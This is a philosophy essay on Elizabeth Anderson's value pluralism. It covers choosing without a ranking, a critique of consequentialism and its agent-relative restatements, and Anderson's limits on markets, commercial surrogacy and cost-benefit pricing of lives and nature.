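Anderson should probably concede that a close friendship is better than money. She can explain why friends refuse the billionaire's offer without claiming incomparability, by appealing to an expressive norm against taking money as a reason to drop a friend. This also fits Raz's observation that many people will move away from their friends for a better-paid job, and nobody is indignant about it. Both choices may bring more money and less of a friend's company, but only someone who accepts the billionaire's offer treats the friend as something to sell.

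### Whether choosing without a ranking is arbitrary

If a person chooses without ranking her options, it may seem that she could just as well have tossed a coin. In Chang's version of this objection, a judge at a piano competition gives the prize for musical talent to Anastice and explains that her phrasing was delightful. Beatrice, who lost, can ask whether her own phrasing was even more delightful, and whether she was the better musician overall. If she was, the judge's explanation doesn't justify his decision.

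Chang thinks that any reason's power to justify a choice depends on how the alternatives compare, even when we can state the reason without mentioning them. The fact that a dinner will be fun doesn't justify going if staying at home would be more fun and fun is all that matters. Similarly, a promise to attend a friend's wedding doesn't justify going if one also promised to attend an uncle's funeral, and attending the funeral would better fulfil one's duty to keep promises.

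Ruth, for example, may say that going to the concert expresses her love for her daughter, but visiting Tom would express her care for him. If she explains that her daughter has a solo, that Tom's sister is already with him, and that Ruth can visit him tomorrow, she has given a good reason to go to the concert. She has compared two ways of spending the evening, given what she owes to both people, rather than her daughter's worth with Tom's.

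Anderson can accept comparisons of this kind, and an inability to rank people need not mean that nobody can rank actions. Her opposition to common scales and Chang's claim about justification could then both be true, since hers would concern the people and things someone values and Chang's would concern the options that person chooses between.

Some choices remain in which neither option is better. The person who becomes a clarinettist has good reasons to become one, so her choice isn't arbitrary in the way choosing to count blades of grass for a living might be. But she has no reason to be a clarinettist *rather than* a lawyer. For Raz, reason determines which options are eligible, and people simply choose among these. That seems acceptable for careers, just as people aren't considered irrational for choosing arbitrarily between identical tins of soup.

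Anderson could add that the choice may depend on a person's ideals. Someone who wants above all to make beautiful things has a reason to choose the clarinet, and another person may not have that reason. Chang would say that the ideal has supplied a covering value, so the careers are comparable for this person. But if two ideals attract her equally, the same question arises about the ideals.

Pluralists often say that practical wisdom enables people to choose well. A wise person sees what matters in a particular situation without applying a formula. Such people exist, but their wisdom doesn't explain why they choose well if "wise" just means that they do. Other contributors to the 1997 collection, and writers whom Chang discusses alongside them, try to explain how people choose. Henry Richardson thinks that people can make their aims more specific until the conflict between them disappears.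 Elijah Millgram thinks that they learn from experience which goods matter in which situations, and Charles Taylor thinks that they consider how each good fits into a whole life. These ways of thinking are recognizable and can be taught, but they don't guarantee an answer.

Chang's own theory has a similar gap. When one option is morally better and another is better for the person choosing, Chang thinks they can still be comparable under a covering value that has no name. Her evidence is that some of these comparisons are easy. For instance, saving a stranger from severe trauma is clearly better overall than sparing oneself a small inconvenience. But in a hard case, telling someone that a nameless value covers both options gives her no more guidance than telling her to be wise.

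### Two sick children

The stakes are higher for a mother who has two sick children, Leila and Sam, and £20,000, which is enough to treat only one of them. Half a course of treatment does nothing. She loves both children, so she can't decide by asking which one is worth more. She also can't give them their due by dividing the money equally, because that would help neither.

If Leila will die without treatment and Sam has a painful illness that will pass, the mother should pay for Leila's treatment. Anderson can easily explain why, since love responds to a child's needs and Leila's need is more urgent. The mother compares their needs but doesn't have to rank the children or add their welfare together.

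Suppose instead that both children will die without treatment, and that it is equally likely to work for either. Their mother has no reason to favour one of them, and tossing a coin seems right. The coin makes her choice arbitrary in one sense, but she has a good reason to use it, since it gives each child an equal chance. If she picked Sam because he walked into the room first, she would also be saving one child, but Leila could reasonably complain that her mother hadn't taken her claim seriously enough.

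The case becomes harder if the treatment has a 90% chance of saving Sam and only a 30% chance of saving Leila. Treating Sam would save 0.9 children on average and tossing a coin would save 0.6, so someone who wants to save as many children as possible will treat Sam. Anderson's instruction to give each good its due offers less clear guidance. Each child might be due an equal chance of treatment, or the mother might owe it to them to use the treatment where it is more likely to work.

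Anderson could look for a principle that the children might have accepted before they knew who would be easier to treat. If each was equally likely to be the easier one, a policy of treating the easier child would give each a 45% chance of survival, compared with 30% from a coin toss. Each child could then prefer that policy for their own sake, without caring about a total. This is a distributive argument for treating Sam, although it may not console Leila, who now knows that she is harder to treat.

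If the mother treats Sam, she still owes Leila something. She should keep looking for money and other doctors, and if these fail, stay with Leila. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism reports that Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams, among others, thought it could be rational to regret what one gave up even after choosing correctly. Anderson's account explains such regret, because saving Sam does nothing for Leila. A mother who loved only a collective would have less to regret once she had saved the most she could.

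This leaves open how large the difference in the children's chances must be before the mother should stop tossing a coin. At 90% and 30%, treating Sam seems right, but at 51% and 50% most parents would probably want to give both children a chance. Anderson offers no rule for the cases in between, and it is hard to see how calling the options on a par would help the mother decide.

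## Whether acting well means bringing about the best outcome

A consequentialist could tell the mother of Leila and Sam to choose the better expected outcome. If the treatment has a 51% chance of saving Sam and a 50% chance of saving Leila, that means treating Sam, unless giving both children a chance is a further good that outweighs the difference. Anderson doesn't think the mother has to reason this way, partly because goods without a common unit have no total to maximize. Anderson also has an argument that would apply even if all goods shared a unit.

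### Anderson's argument

In outline, the argument is:

1. People properly care about people, animals and things, and not only about states of affairs.
2. It makes sense to value most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals, communities and things involved in them.
3. Caring about someone or something brings norms for how to act, and many of these are not norms for producing anything.
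4. So there is no general requirement to maximize the value of outcomes.

If the second premise is true, most outcomes have only extrinsic value in Anderson's sense. She concludes that consequentialists want people to maximize something that matters only because other things do.

Someone might object to the first premise by saying that caring about a child is just wanting certain things to be true of her, such as that she is safe and happy. But a father whose daughter has died still loves her, though almost nothing he wanted for her can happen now. He may want people to remember her, but his love doesn't seem to consist in that wish.

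The first premise is true, but it does little to weaken consequentialism, because a consequentialist can accept it. In *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle*, Hurley describes two views that support consequentialism. On one, states of affairs are the fundamental things of value. On the other, they may not be, but a ranking of states of affairs still captures everything that bears on what people have reason to do. Someone who holds the second view can agree that the father loves his daughter and not a state of affairs, and need only add that while the girl was alive, his choices were between ways the world could go, and that he should have chosen the best.

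### Whether states of affairs matter in themselves

The second premise is more controversial. Hurka's *Value Theory* gives pleasure, knowledge and virtue as examples of states that a theory of value can count as good in themselves, and pain and vice as examples of evils. If a stranger's toothache is bad in itself, its badness doesn't seem to depend on anyone's caring about the stranger.

Anderson can reply that the toothache is bad because it hurts someone who is worth caring about. This explains why making an existing person happier seems different from creating a new person who will be happy. If pleasure mattered apart from whoever feels it, a couple would have the same kind of reason to conceive a cheerful child as to cheer up the child they have, which most parents would find odd.

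The happy egrets from earlier are harder for Anderson to explain. Many people would create a world of happy egrets rather than a world of bare rock, although no particular egret exists yet for them to care about. Knowledge is also a hard case, because a mathematician may want somebody to settle a conjecture, but not for anyone's sake. Anderson could say that the mathematician cares about mathematics, which is a thing and not a state of affairs. But if "things" includes whole subjects, the premise excludes very little.

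Anderson doesn't need the premise to cover every case. In the sentence that Piper quotes, she writes only that it makes sense to value "most" states of affairs in this way. The exceptions allow for a duty to promote some states for their own sake, but not for one that governs all action.

The bigger problem is that people can sensibly maximize things they value only extrinsically. A woman saving for her children's education values the money for their sake, and she may still want as much as she can get. A doctor who cares about her patients may, for their sake, want to save as many as possible. So besides showing that outcomes matter because people matter, Anderson has to establish her third premise, that caring about people sometimes requires something other than the best outcome.

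### Promoting and honouring

The third premise could not be true on Moore's early view. Darwall explains in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value* that *Principia Ethica* reduces the question of what one should do to the question of which available act would produce the most good. But Moore's own test for definitions counts against this reduction, because a woman can be sure that a lie would produce the most good and still ask whether she ought to tell it.

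Philip Pettit defends a similar view without resting it on a definition. He distinguishes promoting a value from honouring it. Someone honours loyalty by being loyal, and promotes it by doing whatever leads to the most loyalty, even if that means betraying a friend. Pettit thinks people should promote values, and honour them only when doing so promotes them. He argues that this is simpler than the alternative. Nearly everyone agrees that people should promote some values, such as health, so his opponents need two responses to values where he needs one, and must also say which response each value requires.

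Pettit's argument begins with values like loyalty, whereas Anderson's begins with people. Ruth can promote Tom's health, but it is hard to see what promoting *Tom* would be. To apply Pettit's view, she would first have to replace Tom with states of affairs, such as his being well and his knowing the truth about his hip. She could choose these only if she knew what caring about Tom involves. If it involves not lying to him, she already has a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on how much honesty there will be in the world.

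Norms for attitudes also don't follow Pettit's pattern. It wouldn't become fitting for you to admire a fraud just because that would stop two other people from admiring him. Schroeder (2007), in *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and ‘Good’*, makes the same point about preferring the worse of two things. He asks why similar limits on action should need a special explanation if nobody is puzzled by these limits on attitudes. This helps Anderson, who derives norms for action from norms for attitudes, but it isn't decisive. Actions usually affect other people more than attitudes do, so it is less surprising that the results of actions should matter.

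Pettit can also press his question in cases where the results are very bad. If keeping a promise to one person would leave a thousand people stranded, it would be callous to justify keeping it by saying that one honours promises rather than promoting them. Anderson would agree, because she thinks the thousand people are worth caring about too. Her premise is that some norms of caring aren't norms of production, so others may be.

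### Love as the motive, outcomes as the standard

Consequentialists can also agree with much of what Anderson writes about motives. Railton (1984) describes two old friends, Lisa and Helen. When Lisa wants to thank Helen for supporting her through a deep depression, Helen replies that Lisa deserved the help after all Lisa had done for her. Lisa may have hoped to hear that Helen helped because she was fond of her. It would be worse still to hear that Helen had compared the available outcomes and found this one best.

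As a solution, Railton proposes the "sophisticated consequentialist", who need not think about outcomes when he acts. His example is Juan, who looks after his wife, Linda, because he loves her. Juan doesn't keep checking whether his life is morally defensible, but he would try to change it if he came to believe that it wasn't. Railton is developing the distinction between what makes an act right and how a person should decide what to do.

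In Railton's example, Juan and Linda live in different cities. One week she sounds low, and he makes an extra trip to see her, spending money that could have helped dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton allows that giving the money away might have done more good, even counting Linda's unhappiness. In that case the trip was wrong by the consequentialist standard. But a man who could leave Linda alone that week might do less good over his lifetime, so Juan may still have the character a consequentialist would want him to have.

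Railton shows that a consequentialist can love someone for her own sake. Juan's willingness to change his life doesn't make his love insincere, since most decent people would leave a marriage that required them to do terrible things. But Anderson can object to how the theory justifies the trip. Juan goes because Linda needs him. If he asks whether he was right to go, her need is only one consideration to weigh, along with the well. If he asks whether he was right to be so attached to her, the answer depends on the good that such attachments do. As with the demon and the cup of mud, that good is a benefit of having the attitude, not something that makes Linda worth loving.

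Railton would probably accept this description but deny that it is a fault, since the people in the village are as real as Linda, and a theory on which Juan never had to consider them would be worse. That seems fair, but Anderson's theory doesn't let him ignore them either. Railton and Anderson disagree about whether comparing outcomes decides what Juan should do once he has considered everyone.

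### Building duties into the outcomes

A consequentialist can go further and count the things Anderson cares about as part of the outcome. *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) notes that Railton's list of goods included autonomy, solidarity and respect as well as happiness. A consequentialist could add the adequate expression of love to that list. But if expression is one more good to promote, Ruth should abandon Tom in hospital whenever doing so would get two other people to visit their friends.

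Promises raise a similar problem. Suppose Nadia has promised to drive her neighbour to a hospital appointment. Omar and Pia have made the same promise to their own neighbours, but are about to go to the beach instead. Nadia could talk them out of it, but only by going to see them now and breaking her own promise. The appointments are equally important, and nobody else can drive.

Many people would say that Nadia should keep her promise. A consequentialist who counts broken promises as bad will conclude that she should break it, because two broken promises are worse than one. Counting Nadia's broken promises as worse than other people's doesn't help, because Omar would then have to break a promise to stop Nadia from breaking one, even though he has the same duty as she does. Schroeder makes the same point using murders instead of broken promises.

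James Dreier, Douglas Portmore and others solve the problem by giving each person a separate ranking of outcomes. Suppose that, relative to any person, her own broken promises count as −5 and everyone else's as −1. The numbers are then:

| | Nadia keeps her promise; Omar and Pia break theirs | Nadia breaks her promise; Omar and Pia keep theirs |
|---|---|---|
| The same ranking for everyone, −1 for each broken promise | −2 | −1 |
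| Relative to Nadia | −2 | −5 |
| Relative to Omar | −6 | −1 |
| Relative to Pia | −6 | −1 |

On the first ranking, Nadia should break her promise. If each person instead maximizes value relative to herself, Nadia should keep it. Omar and Pia should keep theirs too, since going to the beach would only make things worse relative to each of them.

The weights can fit many moral views. With these numbers, Nadia may break her promise if that prevents five other people from breaking theirs, and she must if it prevents six. Someone who thinks she should never break a promise for that reason can follow Dreier's suggestion and give her own promises absolute priority, so that other people's promises only break ties. If she also shouldn't break one promise today to avoid breaking two of her own next week, the ranking has to be relative to times as well as to people. Schroeder notes that Jennie Louise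 and Michael Smith recommend this.

Dreier wanted to free common-sense morality from what he called a stigma, which is that it sounds paradoxical to claim that people must sometimes do less good than they could. In a passage Schroeder quotes, Portmore suggests that even critics of consequentialism are drawn to the thought that nobody acts wrongly by bringing about the best outcome she can. After the restatement, Nadia's defenders can say that she did bring about the outcome that was best relative to her.

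Brown requires a consequentialist restatement of a theory to agree with the original about which acts are right and which are wrong, but not about why. He treats consequentialism as the claim that the right acts are always the ones with the best outcomes, without the further claim that they are right *because* of their outcomes. He cites Anderson's 1996 reply to Sturgeon and Piper for the objection that consequentialists get this explanation the wrong way round, but sets that objection aside to make restating theories as easy as he can. Piper had praised Anderson's critique of consequentialism, but she put "consequentialist" in scare quotes and referred readers to her own article "A Distinction without a Difference" (1982).

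### Theories that resist restatement

Brown defines "the good" generously, as whatever people ought to maximize, and requires a single complete ranking of outcomes that picks out the right acts in every choice. He proves that even on these terms, some theories can't be restated as requirements to maximize the good.

Theories with moral dilemmas don't meet this requirement. Suppose breaking a promise is always wrong, and a man has carelessly promised to be in two places at noon. Whatever he does will be wrong. But a complete ranking of finitely many outcomes always has at least one at the top, so at least one act is always right. Brown also considers rankings with gaps, like those in the previous section. He argues that an act should then count as right if no alternative is better. With finitely many options there is always such an act, so rankings with gaps can't allow for dilemmas either.

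Theories that ask people to do well enough, rather than their best, fail in another way. Brown considers the rule that an act is right if it produces at least 80% as much well-being as any alternative would. In the table, the agent first chooses between A, B and C, and then between A, B and D.

| Outcome | Total well-being | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Right | Right |
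| B | 80 | Wrong | Right |
| C | 120 | Right | Not available |
| D | 60 | Not available | Wrong |

In the first choice the agent needs to produce at least 96, so A is right and B is wrong. A ranking can match this only if A is above B. In the second choice she needs to produce only 80, so B is right too, although A is still available. No single ranking gives both results.

Moralities that let people sacrifice themselves can have the same feature. Ted Sider proposed that an act is right if it is best for everyone in total, or best for everyone except the agent. Suppose Ana can give one unit of well-being to herself and one to Ben, one to Ben only, or one to herself only. She may choose the first, which has the highest total, or the second, which is just as good for Ben, but not the third. If the first option is removed, the other two have equal totals and she may choose either, even though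 the earlier choice implied that the second outranks the third.

Nadia's duty also fails Brown's test, because it requires different rankings for different people. Its defenders could reply that everyone should maximize one thing, goodness relative to oneself, much as all the runners in a race have the goal of winning. Brown tries to represent this with a single ranking of pairs, each made up of an outcome and a person, but finds that too many rankings would work. What Nadia and Omar ought to do doesn't depend on whether an outcome paired with Nadia ranks above or below one paired with Omar, so reordering these pairs relative to each other would not change anyone's duties. This means there is no single ranking that "the good" could refer to.

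This last result depends heavily on requiring exactly one ranking, which Dreier and Portmore could refuse to do. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Oxford Handbook of Value Theory*, Michael Zimmerman defends the more optimistic view that any moral theory can take a consequentialist form, using a notion he calls deontic goodness. He also points out that fitting-attitude theories are compatible with consequentialism as long as fittingness and rightness are distinct. If he is right, Anderson needs her account of action as well as her account of value to rule out consequentialism.

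A consequentialist may also be able to restate Anderson's expressive norms in terms of outcomes. For example, it may be greedy to take the last slice of cake but polite to take the same slice when there is another one left. This looks like the 80% rule, since whether an act is acceptable depends on the other options available. But the outcomes also differ, because in one of them there is still cake on the plate, so a consequentialist can rank them separately.

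### What "better relative to Nadia" means

While Brown asks whether restatement is possible, Schroeder asks what it would explain. He accepts that separate rankings have the right structure for duties like Nadia's, but doubts that anyone has said what they are rankings of.

They don't rank what is better *for* Nadia, since she might have a nicer day at the beach with Omar and Pia, and people often have to keep promises at their own expense. Some philosophers say instead that keeping the promise is better from Nadia's point of view. Schroeder replies that if two broken promises really are worse than one, her point of view is mistaken, and it would be strange to explain her duty by a mistake.

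"Better relative to" might be a technical term that gets its meaning only from the theory. If so, Schroeder suggests replacing "good" with "orange", so that everyone ought to bring about what is most orange-relative-to them. This is the same theory with a different label, but nobody finds it appealing. The version that uses "good" therefore seems to get its appeal from the word's ordinary sense, even though it doesn't use the word in that sense.

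Schroeder admits that a theory can introduce unfamiliar terms if they explain something. Physicists had no everyday notion of an electron, but accepted electrons because of what they explained. Relative value would have to explain something that the duties leave unexplained, and Schroeder doubts that it does. He also complains that the restated theory needs an entry for each person, where an ordinary moral theory has the single entry "do not murder". This seems unfair, since one formula produced all three individual rankings in the table above. But the formula was chosen to fit the duty, and the −5 records that people shouldn't break their own promises to prevent others from breaking theirs, without explaining why.

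Fitting attitudes might give "better relative to" a meaning. Portmore suggests that one outcome is better than another if it is fitting for everyone to prefer it, and better relative to Nadia if it is fitting for *her* to prefer it. Schroeder shows that this leads to a contradiction. If one broken promise is better than two, it is fitting for everyone, including Nadia, to prefer the outcome with one. That outcome is then also better relative to her, so she should break her promise after all.

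One could avoid the contradiction by letting only bystanders' preferences determine what is better. It would be fitting for a bystander to prefer one broken promise and for Nadia to prefer keeping hers. But then "better" means better relative to a bystander, and it is unclear why Nadia needed to defend herself against the charge of making things worse.

Schroeder concludes that what makes consequentialism attractive doesn't carry over to the restated theory, so its defenders need to give other reasons for accepting it. He doesn't claim to have shown that the theory is false. But his conclusion is enough for Anderson's purposes, because an opponent can no longer answer her by pointing out that her norms could be written as a ranking.

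### Nozick's symbolic utility

Robert Nozick proposed a different way to bring expression into a theory of maximizing. In *The Nature of Rationality*, published in the same year as Anderson's book, he suggested that a rational person considers what an act would cause, what it is evidence for, and what it symbolizes. Each of these has a utility and a weight, and she should choose the act with the highest weighted sum. If an act symbolizes something that has ordinary utility, some of that utility passes back to the act, so Nozick didn't think of symbolic utility as a special kind of utility.

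Suppose a woman's brother is unconscious and will die before morning. Staying with him will make no difference to him, and she will lose a night's sleep, which has a utility of −2. Staying also symbolizes their life together, which gives it a symbolic utility of 10. If effects have a weight of 1 and symbols a weight of 0.5, and we leave evidence aside, staying has a total utility of −2 + 5 = 3. Going home has a total of 0, so she should stay. If symbols had a weight of only 0.1, staying would have a total of −1 and she should go home.

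Nozick concedes that the sister has a reason to stay that doesn't depend on what her staying will achieve, and a theory that counted only effects would miss this reason. His theory also doesn't imply that she should leave if doing so would get two other people to sit with their own brothers, since the symbolic utility belongs to her own act.

Nozick may not have captured the reason Anderson has in mind. The sister stays for her brother's sake, and she may not think of the night as standing for anything. If she throws out the milk in his flat the next day, that may also express her love, but it would be odd to call it a symbol. People also find symbolic meaning in acts that make little sense. A man who has cheated his partner, for example, may feel that he has to scrub his hands until they bleed. Nozick needs a reason to give this symbolic utility little weight, and a natural way to find one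 is to ask, as Anderson does, whether the attitude behind it makes sense.

The theories also treat bad reasons differently. Under Anderson and Pildes's norm, a daughter should not take her own discomfort as a reason for staying away from her sick mother. On Nozick's theory, her discomfort always counts against the visit, though the visit's symbolic value will usually outweigh it. So a daughter who visits after finding that the visit is worth slightly more to her than an evening away from unpleasant smells has reasoned well by Nozick's standard but badly by Anderson's. One could remove this difference by giving the discomfort a utility of zero whenever the norm excludes it, but then the norm, not the utility calculation, would determine whether the discomfort counts.

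### What the argument leaves standing

This is also the best reply to the claim that Anderson's rational person is maximizing something. One could very often construct a ranking that that person's choices maximize, and neither Anderson nor Brown's exceptions prove otherwise. But Anderson's argument is about what justifies the choices. Nadia should drive her neighbour because she told him she would and he is relying on her. Saying that the outcome in which she stayed away ranks lower relative to her would add nothing to those reasons.

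The difference shows when circumstances change. If the neighbour rings to say that his sister can take him and Nadia needn't come, anyone who understands why she was going will see that she is now free to talk to Omar and Pia. Someone who knew only that each of Nadia's broken promises counts as −5 would have to add that a promise doesn't count as broken if the person she made it to has let her off. He would have to understand what she owed her neighbour to know that this was the right correction.

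None of this will persuade a consequentialist who rejects the restatement and thinks that Nadia should have broken her promise from the start. He has a real justification, because two more people would have got to hospital and only one would have missed out. To answer him, Anderson has to rely on her third premise and on the judgment that Nadia can care about all three patients without treating her promise to one as a means of getting the other two to their appointments.

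## Markets, prices and cost-benefit analysis

Nadia can decide what to do about her promise by thinking about three neighbours, but a town council considering a bypass through a wood has thousands of residents to think about and needs some way to combine their concerns. Economists suggest finding out how much people would pay for quicker journeys and how much they would pay to keep the wood, then comparing the totals. On this approach, a thing's value depends on how much people want it, whatever their reasons. Anderson thinks this works for hammers and lamps but not for many other goods.

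### The norms of the market

*The Double Bind Revisited* (2025) groups Anderson with Michael Sandel, Michael Walzer, Margaret Jane Radin and Debra Satz, who have all argued against putting certain goods on the market, though for different reasons. Anderson starts from the norms people follow when they buy and sell. The Pomona College course handout *Anderson's criticism of markets* lists five: impersonality, self-interest, exclusive enjoyment, responsiveness to wants, and a reliance on "exit" (taking one's money elsewhere) more than "voice" (having a say). Anderson counts something as a market good if these norms are appropriate for making, distributing and enjoying it.

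Someone buying a hammer follows all five norms. She doesn't need to know the shopkeeper, and once she has paid, they owe each other very little. Each looks after her own interests and expects the other to do the same. The hammer belongs to the buyer alone, so she can stop others from using it. The shopkeeper will sell to anyone who wants a hammer and can pay, without asking what it is for. If the buyer is unhappy with it, she can go elsewhere next time, but she has no say in how the shopkeeper runs the shop.

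These norms suit goods for use. A person may subordinate a lamp to her own ends, so she shouldn't have to justify her taste in lamps to others before she buys one.

Friends choose gifts partly to show that they have thought about the person receiving them, and even a badly chosen tie can do that. An essay in Boston Review describes how market reasoning applies to gifts. People generally know their own preferences best, so it is almost always better to give cash than a tie the recipient may not like. This reasoning treats satisfying preferences as the only point of a gift. Anderson makes a similar contrast about sex. According to a summary by Oxford University Press, she argues that sex can be a shared good in which two people give themselves to each other, but that payment makes it impersonal and lopsided.

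Friendship conflicts with most of the market norms. Friends act for each other's sake and ask about each other's reasons, and someone who feels let down by a friend should usually say so before ending the friendship.

Civic goods also require citizens to have a voice in how they are run. Suppose a town sells its park to a firm that charges £5 for entry. People who can afford the fee may get tidier flower beds, but the town has lost a place where residents could meet whatever their income. Residents can also no longer vote out the people who run the park.

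A good can be partly on the market. Doctors, for example, sell their services but should follow medical standards that their patients' wants and money don't override. Pomona College's handout reports Anderson's worry that for-profit firms will press doctors to perform unnecessary procedures on patients who can pay and to give inferior care to those who can't.

In her 1990 article *The Ethical Limitations of the Market*, Anderson argues as a liberal that a commitment to freedom and autonomy justifies stricter limits on markets once people recognize a plurality of values. She understands freedom as access to a wide range of significant options for expressing different valuations. If every park charged for entry, for example, people would have fewer ways to share a park as citizens, even though they would have more parks to buy their way into.

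A defender of markets can reply that allowing something to be sold usually adds an option without removing any, since people can still give blood in a town where others sell it. Anderson has to answer that the sales change what the gift means or how willing people are to give, which is partly a question of fact.

### Commercial surrogacy

In commercial surrogacy, a couple pays a woman to bear a child they will raise. According to Joseph, the surrogate has to give up both her parental rights and her love for the child. Anderson argues that commercial surrogacy wrongly applies market norms to the woman's pregnancy and to the child.

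Suppose Grace agrees to carry a child for Daniel and Marie for £20,000, under a contract with three conditions:

- The couple pays only if Grace hands over a living child.
- The couple may refuse a child with a disability.
- Grace can't change her mind.

The first condition makes the £20,000 look like the price of a child, unlike a midwife's salary, which she receives even when a birth goes badly. The second treats the baby like a lamp that a customer can return if it's faulty, whereas Anderson says parental love doesn't depend on the child's qualities. The third applies even if Grace comes to love the child during the pregnancy. Anderson thinks this fails to respect her, because it ignores her developing view of what she is doing. It is also inconsiderate, since an agency that wants a smooth handover has a motive to discourage or belittle her love.

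A government could prohibit all three conditions. The couple would then pay Grace each month for her time and the risk to her health and have to accept the child, and Grace would have some weeks after the birth to decide whether to keep it. Anderson could still object that Grace has conceived a child to give it up for money, and that a parent holds her rights in trust for the child and shouldn't sell them. But Grace may mainly want Daniel and Marie to have a family, and need the money because she will miss several months of work. And if the embryo came from the couple, it is less clear that she has any parental rights to sell. Anderson's argument is therefore more convincing against particular contracts than against every form of paid surrogacy.

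Satz's *Markets in Women's Reproductive Labor* gives the name "asymmetry thesis" to the view that markets in reproductive labour are more problematic than other labour markets. Anderson needs to defend such an asymmetry, since other jobs also require people to manage their attachments. A nanny, for example, may love a child for four years and then have to say goodbye when the family moves. One difference is that nobody asks her to give up a role as the child's mother. Another is that she can usually resign if the job becomes unbearable, but Grace can't pause her pregnancy.

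### Pricing safety and nature

Cost-benefit analysts use money to compare gains and losses even when nobody is buying or selling them. Safety is a common example. Suppose 10,000 roofers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year in return for £900 more in wages. Together they receive £9 million, and on average one of them dies. An analyst would say that the value of a statistical life is:

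£900 ÷ (1/10,000) = £9 million

If a safety rule would save two lives a year, a cost-benefit analyst who values each life at £9 million counts its benefit as £18 million. The rule passes if it costs £15 million and fails if it costs £20 million. The £9 million is the sum of what many people accepted for taking small risks, not an amount for which any one of them agreed to die.

Anderson objects to treating those wages as a measure of how much the roofers value their lives. One roofer may have taken the job because he has three children and the only other work nearby pays much less. His choice shows what he will do for his family in that situation. He may also think the law should stop employers from offering him such a choice, and he can vote for a stricter rule while still working on the roof.

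An economist could respond by asking what the roofer would pay for a rule that applied to everyone. That answers the worry that he can't change the industry on his own, but the amount would still depend on how much money he has. If people in a rich district would each pay £900 to avoid a small risk from an incinerator, and people in a poor district £300, adding up payments favours putting it in the poor district. Analysts can avoid this by using one figure for every life. But then they are no longer measuring what each person would pay, presumably because they think people's lives should count equally.

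Payments also leave out people's reasons. One homeowner might pay £500 to keep refugees off her street, and her neighbour might pay £500 to keep its trees. An analyst who records only the amounts has to count them equally. At a public meeting, other residents could ask the first homeowner to justify herself and give her answer little weight. The analyst could exclude the first homeowner's £500, but would then have to judge her reason, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

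Anderson denies that what people pay as consumers shows what they would endorse as citizens. Suppose Hannah would happily pay a £2 toll to use the bypass every morning, but votes against building it because she wants her town to look after its old woods. On Anderson's view, Hannah is answering two different questions, so she isn't being hypocritical. As a consumer she considers what she wants, given the existing roads, and doesn't owe anyone an explanation, but as a citizen she considers what the town should do together and needs reasons that other people could accept.

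Voters can be careless, though. Hannah pays the toll herself, but her vote costs her almost nothing and is unlikely to decide the matter. She may also live far from the road where lorries now pass a primary school. So Anderson's distinction supports making Hannah listen to parents from the school before she votes, and perhaps showing her the traffic figures too, rather than replacing the cost-benefit analysis with a quick poll.

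### What a stated payment expresses

Analysts sometimes use contingent valuation, surveys that ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold, such as the survival of a remote bird colony. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people's answers are better understood as expressions of attitudes than as economic preferences.

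Their best-known example comes from a 1992 survey by William Desvousges and colleagues about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died this way each year, and said how much they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. That works out to a price of 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third.

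Kahneman and colleagues suggest that most people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a dollar figure on how the picture makes them feel. They report similar results from other surveys. Residents of four western US states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in those states than to protect one. People in Britain would pay 29% more to prevent three times as many road injuries.

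Defenders of these surveys blame poor technique when people ignore numbers, and people don't always ignore them. When a survey about drinking water made a risk 600 times larger, the amount people said they would pay rose from $3.78 to $15.23. People also respond more to quantity when the same person sees several quantities. But Kahneman and colleagues argue that even these responses are too weak or have the wrong pattern to fit economic theory. Their evidence comes only from hypothetical questions about public issues, so it doesn't show that people have no preferences when they buy things like shoes.

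Anderson can welcome the finding that a person may express an attitude by naming a sum of money. But the attitudes in this research are simpler than hers. Each has a direction, for or against, and an intensity. In one study, 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged 37 public problems, each person using one of four measures: what they would pay, how far they supported an intervention, how important the problem was, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The problems ranked in much the same order on each measure, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.87. Kahneman and colleagues think a single feeling underlies all four measures.

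That isn't clear evidence for monism. The questions measured how much people favoured something and not in what way, so they couldn't distinguish respect from love or awe. Someone might rate saving a species and housing the homeless as equally important while having very different attitudes to a falcon and to a person sleeping in a doorway.

The survey also doesn't show that the respondents were right to ignore the number of birds. If each bird is worth some concern, 200,000 deaths should bother people more than 2,000. Anderson can accept this as easily as an economist can, since on her theory outcomes matter because of the creatures they affect.

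### Refusing to set a price

Some people refuse to put a price on certain things and get angry with anyone who asks them to. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied this reaction in two experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000). For the first, they recruited 127 students from campus political groups and identified 90 with consistent views: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food and a house, and nine sales that the researchers expected to be taboo, including sales of votes, body parts and surrogacy contracts.

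Average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo sales and 2.68 for the ordinary ones, on a scale from 1 to 7 that combined anger, harsh judgments of people who would permit the sale, and a desire to avoid those people. The libertarians felt little outrage at either kind of sale. Liberals and conservatives were also more willing to volunteer against a law allowing the sale of adoption rights if they had just read about the taboo sales. For example, the liberals' average willingness rose from 4.35 to 5.68.

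In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager who could either pay $1 million for a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or spend the money on things like equipment and salaries. In another version, there was one liver and two sick boys. The researchers also varied what Robert chose and how long he took. Some of the average outrage scores were:

| Robert's choice | Decides quickly | Decides after long thought |
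|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money on the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

People were angrier with a manager who saved Johnny after long thought than with one who saved him at once, although Johnny survived either way. When the manager had to choose between two boys, long thought made people less angry. This fits Anderson's claim that people care about the reasons someone is willing to consider, as well as what he does. Tetlock and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people find a trade taboo when it brings market pricing into a relationship they govern by different rules. That is close to Anderson's view of degradation, but it is a claim about when people get upset, not about whether the trade is wrong. People have been outraged by interracial marriage too, and libertarians' calm about selling votes doesn't show that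 votes should be for sale.

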